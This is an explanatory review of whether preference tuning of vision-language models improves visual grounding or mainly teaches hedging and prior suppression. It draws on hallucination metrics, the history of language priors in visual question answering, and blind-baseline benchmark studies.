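# Does Preference Tuning Fix Grounding Failures or Teach Models to Hedge?

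## What does preference tuning change, and what could a lower hallucination rate mean?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. These models caption photographs, answer questions about charts and street scenes, and describe surroundings to people who cannot see them. Their answers often contain hallucinations, meaning content that the image does not support, such as a bench that is not there, a wrong colour or an extra person. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check the answers of GPT-4V, the most advanced model in their comparison, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9 percent of them.

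Preference tuning has become the standard training remedy for hallucination. Developers collect two answers to the same question about an image, mark the one they prefer, and train the model to favour it. The reported gains are large. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and cut the share of its image descriptions with at least one hallucinated object from 54.5 to 10.5 percent.

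A drop of that size does not by itself show that tuning improved the model's grounding, which is the dependence of its answers on the relevant evidence in the image. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, points out that a model can also lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. The four tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B at the centre of that study do name fewer objects than the untuned base model. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, raise the same doubt about methods that change only how a model generates text. Across six such methods and three models, lower hallucination often came with less informative descriptions.

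### From an image and a question to an answer

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts that these models generally share. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers that represent its contents. An alignment network converts those numbers into a form the language model can take in alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, then use captioned images to join the two, and finally train the joined model on questions and instructions about images.

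The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, give the general formula, which with the image written out separately becomes

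$$\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

where $m$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$. The image and the words feed the same prediction, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each of them contributes.

Here a language prior, the model's expectation of an answer from the words alone, can determine the answer. In an example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a captioning model described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. A classifier that received only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model that received only the preceding words predicted "fork", then "spoon", then "bowl", so the false object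 came from the sentence. Across the captioning models the paper compared, those that hallucinated more also made errors that agreed more closely with the text-only predictions.

Researchers can produce the same effect deliberately by degrading the image. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, added noise to a picture of a knife and a plate and checked which word the model would write after "knife and". At a moderate noise level, when a person could still easily recognise the picture, "fork" became more likely than "plate". At higher levels, "pixel" was the most likely word because the noise had become the most visible thing in the picture.

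Many of the false guesses are common objects. Li and colleagues examined four models on COCO, a large set of annotated everyday photographs, and found that on average between 42 and 55 percent of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent in the set. A model's prior expectations are often right when an object is blurred or half hidden, because forks, for example, do tend to lie beside plates. A training method that weakens these expectations therefore removes correct guesses along with wrong ones.

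### How developers make preference pairs

Preference pairs come from people correcting a model's answers, AI systems judging them, or someone inserting errors into a good answer. Each method creates its own differences between the preferred and rejected text, and the model can learn from any of them, including those the developers did not intend.

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues took about 1,400 prompts, collected answers from a model called Muffin and asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2 percent of the corrections, positions for 20.3 percent and numbers for 16.5 percent. The team found that having annotators rank two long answers instead worked poorly, because each answer has its own flaws, annotators disagree,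 and a model trained on the rankings may pick up incidental habits of wording.

RLAIF-V replaces the annotator with a second model. Yu and colleagues sampled several answers from one model to the same prompt, changing only the random seed so that the answers shared a style. A language model split each answer into separate factual claims, such as that a clock reads around 11:20, and each claim became a yes/no question for an open vision-language model. An answer's score was minus the number of claims the vision-language model judged false, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was preferred. To keep the trained model from learning to write short answers, they dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average.

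That scoring rule subtracts a point for every false claim and adds nothing for a true one. An answer with four true claims and one false claim therefore loses to an answer of equal length with two true claims and some padding. Balancing word counts does not remove the advantage of padding, so even a careful pipeline of this kind can reward answers with less substance.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, combined AI feedback with existing human annotations. They had a model describe images, then gave GPT-4 the descriptions with detailed annotations of each image and had it correct the errors it found. GPT-4 then rewrote the original and corrected descriptions in one style. This rewriting was essential because, without it, the preferred answers had GPT-4's style and the rejected ones had the original model's. DPO, the training method they used, exploited this difference,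 and the tuned model became less fluent until it repeated the same word or sentence over and over.

Inserting errors into existing answers is the cheapest way to get preference data. Zhou and colleagues took 17,000 examples from LLaVA's own training data and kept the existing answers as the preferred ones. To create the rejected answers, they asked GPT-4V to add plausible mistakes: objects that often appear alongside those in the image, altered relations and wrong attributes.

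One of their pairs describes a photograph of two men in a small boat with a television on board. In the preferred description, one man stands near the centre of the boat, the other rows, and the man in a headscarf watches the television. The rejected description keeps the boat, the rowing and the television, but adds fishing poles and says that one man is sitting and fishing. The invented poles are more typical of a small boat than the real television is. Training can make the model favour the preferred description by making its output depend on whether poles are visible. It can do so equally well by making "fishing poles" an unlikely phrase after "boat", whatever the photograph shows.

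Two papers from 2026 use variants of these procedures. In *HII-DPO*, the model being trained writes both answers in each pair, and an object detector checks the objects they name. The pipeline looks for pairs that begin identically and diverge at one sentence. The experiments in *DA-DPO* use 180,000 existing pairs, whose rejected answers come from prompting with a weakened image and from having a language model inject errors.

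### The DPO loss

Most of these projects train with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text-only models. In the older approach, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's output, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO has the same goal but uses a single loss computed directly on the pairs.

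The derivation is short. Write $x$ for the whole input, $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The model $\pi^*$ that strikes the best balance between reward and drift satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, then sets the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another according to the difference of their rewards. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute.

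Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write the loss for a vision-language model with the image explicit. It rests on a ratio, the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}$$

Averaged over the training pairs, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

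The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the image and $q$ the question.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ("winning" and "losing").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Its weights $\theta$ change.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the base model.
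- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the tuned model may move from the reference. Wang and colleagues used 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the ratios. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

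However, the loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected answer a hundred times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.52, even though the model has become less likely to produce the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues observed that the probability of the preferred answer often does drop during training. The probability taken from both answers moves to other outputs, and the loss does not determine which ones.

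The point where two answers diverge also matters. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening the two answers share contributes equally to both and cancels out when they are compared. In the boat example, both descriptions begin with two men in a small boat on the water. The preferred description then has a full stop, while the rejected one has a comma followed by the fishing poles. This pair therefore trains the model, among other things, to end the sentence there.

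Finally, both ratios contain the same image $m$. Because the loss never compares one answer under two different images, a model can satisfy it by telling the two answers apart from their wording alone. Wang and colleagues tested that possibility by training with the images removed.

### How CHAIR, AMBER and POPE count errors

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the oldest of the three standard measures. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two forms:

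$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

To compute CHAIR, a program searches the caption for 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms, and compares the matches with the objects that people marked in the image or mentioned in their own captions. CHAIR does not count errors of colour, number or position, or objects outside those 80 kinds.

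A model's CHAIRi score changes with caption length and the wording of the request, even when its ability to interpret images stays the same. Li and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and then "a brief description" of the same images. Between the first request and the second, LLaVA's average length rose from 64.3 to 90.7 words and its CHAIRi from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. mPLUG-Owl's average length rose from 35.8 to 98.5 words and its CHAIRi from 14.8 to 30.2 percent.

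AMBER adds coverage, the share of objects really in the image that a description names. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images, chosen so as to avoid those used in training, and asked models to describe them. If $R$ is the set of annotated-vocabulary objects in a description and $A$ the set of objects in the image, then

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

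AMBER also reports two other scores, Hal and Cog. Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one false object. Cog is the share of named objects that annotators had listed in advance as absent but easy to imagine in that scene, so it comes closest to counting the guesses a prior would produce. AMBER also includes yes/no questions.

Hallucination scores can rank models in opposite orders. In the AMBER results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR score than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent) and higher coverage (67.1 against 49.4 percent), but more of its descriptions contained an error (30.7 against 23.6 percent). A model that names more objects has more chances to get one wrong, and a single mistake is enough for the whole description to count as an error.

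POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, uses questions instead of captions. Li and colleagues ask whether a given object is in the image, and half of the questions concern objects that are there. The absent objects fall into three sets. The random set uses objects drawn at random, the popular set uses objects that are frequent across the whole collection, and the adversarial set uses those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. A typical adversarial question would be about a fork when the picture shows a plate but no fork.

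POPE's questions are balanced between yes and no, so a model that always answers yes scores 50 percent accuracy. Some early models came close to this. On the random set, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96 percent of the questions and was right on 53 percent. Reports of POPE accuracy should therefore include the share of yes answers, called the yes ratio. If a model leans heavily towards yes, shifting its answers towards no can raise its accuracy even when it extracts nothing more from the image.

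### Three explanations, and what would tell them apart

A crude formula helps to state the explanations exactly. Suppose that the log-odds of a model naming or affirming an object are

$$a + b \times (\text{how expected the object is from the words}) + c \times (\text{how strongly the image shows it})$$

where $a$ is a general readiness to commit, $b$ the weight of the language prior and $c$ the weight of the visual evidence. Real models do not add things up so neatly, but each explanation corresponds to a change in a different term.

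*Better use of evidence* means that $c$ rises. With the words held fixed, the tuned model is more likely to name an object when the image shows it and less likely to when the image does not.

*Learned abstention or hedging* means that $a$ falls. Abstention is withholding an answer, either openly by refusing or silently by leaving a claim out. Hedging includes abstention as well as qualified wording such as "possibly a fork". The model ranks the candidate objects as it did before, but it stops higher up the list and so commits to fewer of them.

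*Prior suppression* means that $b$ falls. Likely guesses become less probable whatever the image shows, so the probability of "fork" drops for tables with a fork as well as for tables without one.

One training run can produce all three, and the boat pair alone contains a reason for each. The poles are absent from the photograph, the preferred sentence is shorter, and training marks the expected phrase "fishing poles" as bad.

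The hallucination rate cannot distinguish better grounding from hedging, as a simple example shows. Suppose a photograph of a park has six annotated objects: a man, a dog, a bench, a bicycle, a backpack and a car. The base model writes that a man and a dog are playing with a frisbee near a bench and a bicycle. It names five objects, and the frisbee is wrong, so CHAIRi is 20 percent. The tuned model writes that a man and a dog are resting near a bench. It names three objects, all correct, so CHAIRi is zero.

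The tuned model may make better use of the evidence that there is no frisbee, and have dropped the bicycle by chance. It may name only its three most probable objects. Or tuning may have made "frisbee" improbable after a mention of a man and a dog in a park, in which case the model would omit it even if the man were holding one. The hallucination rate is zero in all three cases, but coverage falls from four of the six objects to three. The usual combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are correct. It falls from 73 to 67 percent, so the caption without errors is worse by that standard.

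Some readers would still want a model that says less. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research which found that visually impaired users of automatic captions differ in whether they value coverage or correctness more. A developer may reasonably choose to have a model say less, but it is a mistake to report that choice as an improvement in grounding.

Other measurements can separate the explanations, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The image-swap test in the table checks whether the image affects the score by scoring the same text with the right image and with a wrong one.

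| Measurement after tuning | Better use of evidence | Learned abstention or hedging | Prior suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Holds or rises | Falls, least certain objects first | Falls for expected objects even when present; holds for unusual ones |
| Yes ratio on balanced questions | Moves towards 50 percent, and accuracy rises by more than the shift explains | Falls for present and absent objects alike | Falls mainly for common and commonly paired objects, present or absent |
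| Image-swap test | Stronger preference for real over absent objects with the right image only | Little change in that preference with either image | Expected words lose probability to the same degree with either image |
| Refusals on answerable questions | No rise | Rise | Little change |
| Refusals on unanswerable questions | Rise, if the model may decline | Rise by a similar amount | Little change, or some rise where the default guess has gone |
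| Confidence | Higher on right answers, lower on wrong ones | Lower on right and wrong answers alike | Lower on expected answers, right or wrong |

The image-swap test bears most directly on the question. The terms with $a$ and $b$ in the formula are the same under both images, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the term with $c$. However, the test scores text chosen in advance, and the results may differ for captions the model writes itself. Coverage is easier to measure on a model's own output, but abstention and prior suppression both lower it, and distinguishing them requires checking which objects disappeared.

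A tuned model that declines only the questions an image cannot answer is abstaining, but it could hardly do so selectively without using the image or at least the wording of the question. A rise in refusals on both answerable and unanswerable questions is a reason to suspect hedging. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and a uniform drop in confidence can improve it in an overconfident model. Better use of evidence also requires a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

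## What did visual question answering research learn about models that guess from the question?

Researchers found systems that answered questions about images without using the image years before anyone preference-tuned a vision-language model. They were working on visual question answering (VQA), in which a system receives a photograph and a question such as "What color is the dog?" and returns a short answer. The systems of that period were classifiers that combined image features with an encoding of the question, then picked from a fixed list of the one to three thousand most frequent answers in the training data.

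### Common answers in the first large dataset

The standard VQA dataset had about 204,000 COCO images and 614,000 questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, showed that a system could answer many of these questions without the images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Answering yes to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87 percent of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and few people ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. A language-only system scored 48.2 percent on the whole dataset, against 60.4 percent for the best system that also received the images.

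To make correct answers depend on the image, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers a question, its image and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A system that receives only the question gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. It is not fully balanced, because workers found no suitable second image for 22 percent of the questions.

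Systems trained on the old data did worse on the new data. The best one dropped from 60.4 to 54.2 percent, and retraining it on the full balanced data brought it back to 59.1. The language-only system still reached 43.0 percent after the same retraining. Pairing had made guessing less effective, but the training and test questions still had similar answer frequencies, so a system could learn the common answers in training and guess them on the test.

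### A test with different answer frequencies

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by building a dataset called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or test. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into the same set if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog may go into the other. In the first version of VQA-CP, "tennis" is the most frequent training answer to "what sport" questions and "skiing" is the most frequent test answer. Nearly every word and answer in the test questions also occurs in training, so unfamiliar vocabulary explains little of the results that followed.

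Every system they tested did much worse. On the second version, VQA-CP v2, the question-only system scored 16.0 percent, down from 43.0 on VQA v2. The strongest system with images scored 36.3, down from 59.7, and its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.9 to 41.0 percent. A system that failed to extract anything from the image would have stayed near 50 percent on those questions, so the lower score means that the training frequencies were biasing the system toward wrong answers.

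VQA-CP exposed reliance on language priors more clearly than VQA v2 had. It also made higher scores harder to interpret, because any change that weakens the prior raises the score, whether or not the system makes better use of the image.

### Gains from the wrong image regions

Two methods soon reported gains of 8 to 10 percentage points on VQA-CP v2, and their developers credited better grounding. Human Importance Aware Network Tuning (HINT) and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) both fine-tune a trained system on examples for which people have indicated the relevant parts of the image. Both rely on a measure of how strongly an image region $v_i$ affects the probability of an answer $a$, given the image $\mathcal{I}$ and the question $\mathcal{Q}$:

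$$S(a, v_i) = \big(\nabla_{v_i} P(a \mid \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{Q})\big)^{T} \mathbf{1}$$

The gradient measures how much the answer's probability changes with a small change in each feature of the region, and multiplying by a vector of ones sums those changes. HINT penalises the system when its ranking of regions by this sum differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does, or when the region that matters most for the right answer affects wrong answers even more.

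Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human information was responsible for the gains by repeating the fine-tuning with that information corrupted. In one condition they replaced each human importance score with one minus that score, which pushed the system towards the regions people had considered irrelevant. In another they assigned fixed random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The baseline was a system called UpDn, and the accuracies are means over five runs.

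| Regions used in fine-tuning | HINT, all questions | SCR, all questions | HINT, yes/no only | SCR, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Relevant, from people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 66.9 | 74.7 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 | 67.1 | 74.7 |

The wrong regions worked as well as the right ones. Within each method, the variants did not differ significantly from one another (p ≥ 0.3), although every variant differed significantly from the baseline. The variants also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. HINT with human cues matched its spoiled versions on about 90 to 92 percent of test questions, compared with only 84 percent for the baseline.

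Shrestha and colleagues attributed the gains to regularization, meaning any pressure that keeps a system from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0 percent to 73.9 with HINT and 75.9 with SCR. On VQA v2, where the answer frequencies do not change, the same fine-tuning lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent for both. They then built a method with no visual cues at all, using the loss

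$$L = \text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal{A}), \mathcal{A}_{gt}\big) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal{A}), \mathbf{0}\big)$$

Here BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong scores. $P(\mathcal{A})$ is the list of scores for all possible answers, $\mathcal{A}_{gt}$ is the list of correct scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. The second term pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the correct ones. A model trained with this term applied to 1 percent of the training data scored 48.9 percent on VQA-CP v2, matching methods that needed human annotation.

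Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP v2 training set, but "yes" is more common in the test set, so a system that answers "no" less often gains accuracy automatically. Accuracy on counting questions, which should benefit most from better localisation, changed little, from 12.0 percent to 13.8 with HINT and 11.5 with SCR. In the formula for the three explanations, $b$, the weight of the language prior, had fallen.

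Human cues did have some effect on how the image was used. They raised the correlation between HINT's region rankings and people's from 0.01 to 0.10, the highest of any variant. But for 70 percent of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant. A method can therefore improve grounding a little and raise the benchmark score a lot, even when the better grounding contributes almost nothing to the higher score.

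Shrestha and colleagues' result is the closest precedent for doubting that preference tuning improves grounding, but it does not show that training on visual cues must fail. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that the image features in these experiments often lacked the information the question required, so the models could not learn to rely on it. When they corrected the training and test conditions, grounding methods could be much more effective. Shrestha and colleagues' result therefore concerns the cause of the published gains and leaves open what the same methods could do with better inputs.

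### How to score well on VQA-CP without reading the image

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020), which Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan co-wrote, criticized the benchmark more broadly. It showed that deliberately useless systems could beat the published ones. The simplest counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training set, then picks test answers at random with those frequencies inverted, so that rare answers become common. It never processes the image or the rest of the question. It scored 83.3 percent on yes/no questions and 49.3 percent on number questions, above every published method in the comparison. On all other questions, which have hundreds of possible answers, it scored almost zero.

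A second trick is to discard the top answer of an ordinary trained system. This raised yes/no accuracy on the VQA-CP test from 43.0 to 82.4 percent, but lowered it from 79.5 to 44.1 percent on questions held out from the training set, where answer frequencies matched those in training.

Developers had missed such losses because of how they tested. Many chose their settings using the test set, since VQA-CP has no validation set. They checked performance under ordinary conditions by retraining their system on VQA v2, where yes and no are closer to balanced and inverting the frequencies has little effect. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same trained system on both kinds of data and concentrating on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

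One of Teney and colleagues' own methods resembles later attempts to make training depend on the image. It pairs each question with a random image and lowers the score of the correct answer for that pair. At a high setting, it reached 55.4 percent on the VQA-CP test, above the best published result of 52.0, but accuracy on held-out training questions dropped from 64.7 to 54.2. At a milder setting, accuracy on the harder "other" questions rose from 44.0 to 46.0 percent on the test set and fell from 55.7 to 53.4 on the held-out set. The researchers thought this milder version might be a real improvement, but the overall score could not have shown this because yes/no and number questions dominated it.

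### Testing current models without images

Blind baselines, which are models trained or tested without the image, became more informative once the systems contained large language models, because a language model can answer many questions from general knowledge. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that GeminiPro, given only the text, scored 42.9 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images from 30 subjects. Random choice gives 22.1 percent, and GeminiPro-Vision, the corresponding vision-language model, scored 44.4 percent with the images. Some questions contain their own answer, such as one asking for the shape of "the round dirt circle".

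Other question sets depend far more on the image. On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, GPT-4V scored 17.6 percent without images and 69.6 percent with them. A score without images therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and a result on one set is weak evidence about another.

The same paper defines two quantities for separating the contributions. If $S_v$ is a model's score with images, $S_{wv}$ its score without them and $S_t$ the score of the language model it was built from, then

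$$\text{multi-modal gain} = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad \text{multi-modal leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

The second quantity is meant to catch test questions that the model memorised during training on images and text. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 43.6 percent on MMMU without images, while its underlying language model scored 25.7. Such a gap can also arise because text-only models often decline to answer questions about a missing picture, and multimodal training can remove that tendency. GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.1 percent on the SEED benchmark when asked directly and 26.8 percent after two worked examples, which the team used to reduce refusals. GPT-4V scored 28.4 percent on SEED without images, so its "leakage" is 18.3 points measured against GPT-4 Turbo's first score and 1.6 against its second.

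The MMStar benchmark started with 22,401 existing questions. Its developers gave them to eight language models without the images, dropped every question that more than two models answered correctly, and selected 1,500 of the rest by hand. On the selected questions, text-only models scored close to the 24.6 percent expected from random choice.

Two years later, frontier models still did well without images on widely used benchmarks. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images or videos from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without telling them that anything was missing. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. In a separate test of 200 questions about nonexistent images, all the frontier models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average.

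The team also fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percent. A short test of an existing model would not have revealed how well the answers could be guessed from the wording. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) turns this into a general procedure that trains a text-only model on one part of a benchmark, tests it on the rest, rotates the parts, and flags the questions the model can answer.

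The wording of a blind test can also affect its results. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in most question categories when they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They suggest that a model behaves differently when it assumes an image is there, though they did not identify the mechanism. A blind baseline that explicitly asks for a guess may therefore understate how well a model can do from the text alone.

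As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent, below the roughly 20 percent expected from random choice among five options. The filter itself causes part of this drop. It keeps only questions that every model gets wrong without the image, so relying on priors leads to wrong answers, much as it did in VQA-CP. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the filtered scores as relative comparisons among the models used for filtering.

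A high blind score also does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer given with the image present does not directly show whether the model used the image. Researchers can only compare that answer with the one given without the image, and a model may reach the same answer in two different ways.

Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing the text while keeping the picture's content. In *From Mirage to Grounding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write hardware code from circuit diagrams. The prompt included the names of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and names such as "sum" and "cout" reveal what the circuit does. GPT-5.4 produced working code for 45.5 percent of the tasks with the diagram and 47.9 percent with a blank image. When the team replaced the names with neutral labels in both the text and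 the diagram, GPT-5.4 scored 24.6 percent with the diagram and 6.6 percent with a blank image. The diagram was useful to GPT-5.4, but the original test had hidden this. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.6 still did slightly better with the blank image after the change, scoring 15.0 percent against 11.4 percent with the diagram.

### Correcting for chance

Dividing blind accuracy by normal accuracy, as Asadi and colleagues do, credits a model for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of a set of balanced yes/no questions correctly with images and 50 percent without. It has extracted nothing from the wording, yet it "keeps" 71 percent of its accuracy. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both figures:

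$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ is accuracy without the image, $a_{\text{image}}$ accuracy with it, and $c$ the accuracy expected from guessing. For multiple-choice questions $c$ is the average of one divided by the number of options, and for free-form answers it is zero. A value of 0 means that the blind model does no better than chance, and a value of 1 that the image adds nothing to accuracy.

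Correcting for chance can change the conclusion. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model, on BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. The raw ratios of accuracy without images to accuracy with images were almost the same, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse, but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. These figures imply that guessing would have achieved about 77 percent of the model's accuracy with images on BLINK and about 56 percent on MathVerse. Chance therefore accounts for most of the model's accuracy without images on BLINK, while on MathVerse the model kept about two thirds of its above-chance accuracy when the images were removed.

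The same formula makes earlier results comparable. In the 2024 figures behind MMStar, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which many preference-tuning studies use, keeps 0.63 of its above-chance accuracy on MMMU and 0.32 on SEED without the images. The counts that Asadi and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA give about 0.57, compared with a raw ratio of 0.71. The *Mirage* finding therefore still holds there after correcting for chance, but the effect is smaller.

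Scoring questions in pairs also avoids the problem. Ye and colleagues paired each question with two images that differ in one fact, which changes the answer, and gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both. A model whose most probable answer doesn't depend on the image scores zero. This method uses Goyal and colleagues' idea from 2016, but scores each pair as a unit.

### Language priors in 2025 and 2026

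Images that contradict expectations are a more direct test, because a model that follows its prior gives a predictable wrong answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) uses pictures of 91 familiar animals, each with an extra leg, and asks how many legs there are. *CounterCount* (2026) does the same with other parts, such as ears and wheels. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) pairs each of 300 questions with one image that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. People scored about 98 percent, while the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70 percent.

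*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) covers five domains, from everyday objects to medical images, and finds that errors on altered images systematically follow the prior. Showing a model the original and altered images together sometimes helped but did not reliably remove the errors.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) criticise the design of older tests of this kind. Models differ in their expectations, and agreement between them was below 80 percent. More than 15 percent of the items in existing benchmarks can be answered correctly without the image, because of luck, hints in the wording, or a supposedly surprising answer that the model expected anyway. Many of the pictures also show impossible things, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to its expectations.

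ViSiP-Bench is a benchmark of 4,500 questions about rare but possible scenes. Each model first answers without the image, which reveals its prior. The prior adherence rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model repeats after receiving the image. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the 24 models, at 26.0 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 28.6 and InternVL3.5-38B at 30.0. The rate was 42.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 67.1 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

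In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models repeated a wrong expectation less often. The rate fell from 51.5 to 30.0 percent between the smallest and largest InternVL3.5 models, and from 63.2 to 37.0 percent in the Qwen2.5-VL family. Ma and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better. That conclusion fits some categories of question better than the overall results, because size brought no consistent advantage within them. Strong models in 2026 still repeated a wrong expectation on roughly a quarter of these questions, which were chosen to be difficult in this way.

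### What carries over to preference tuning

One difference that limits the comparison with present systems is that a VQA classifier always returned an answer from its list. It could not hedge as a preference-tuned model can, by declining to answer, qualifying its answer or leaving an object out of a description.

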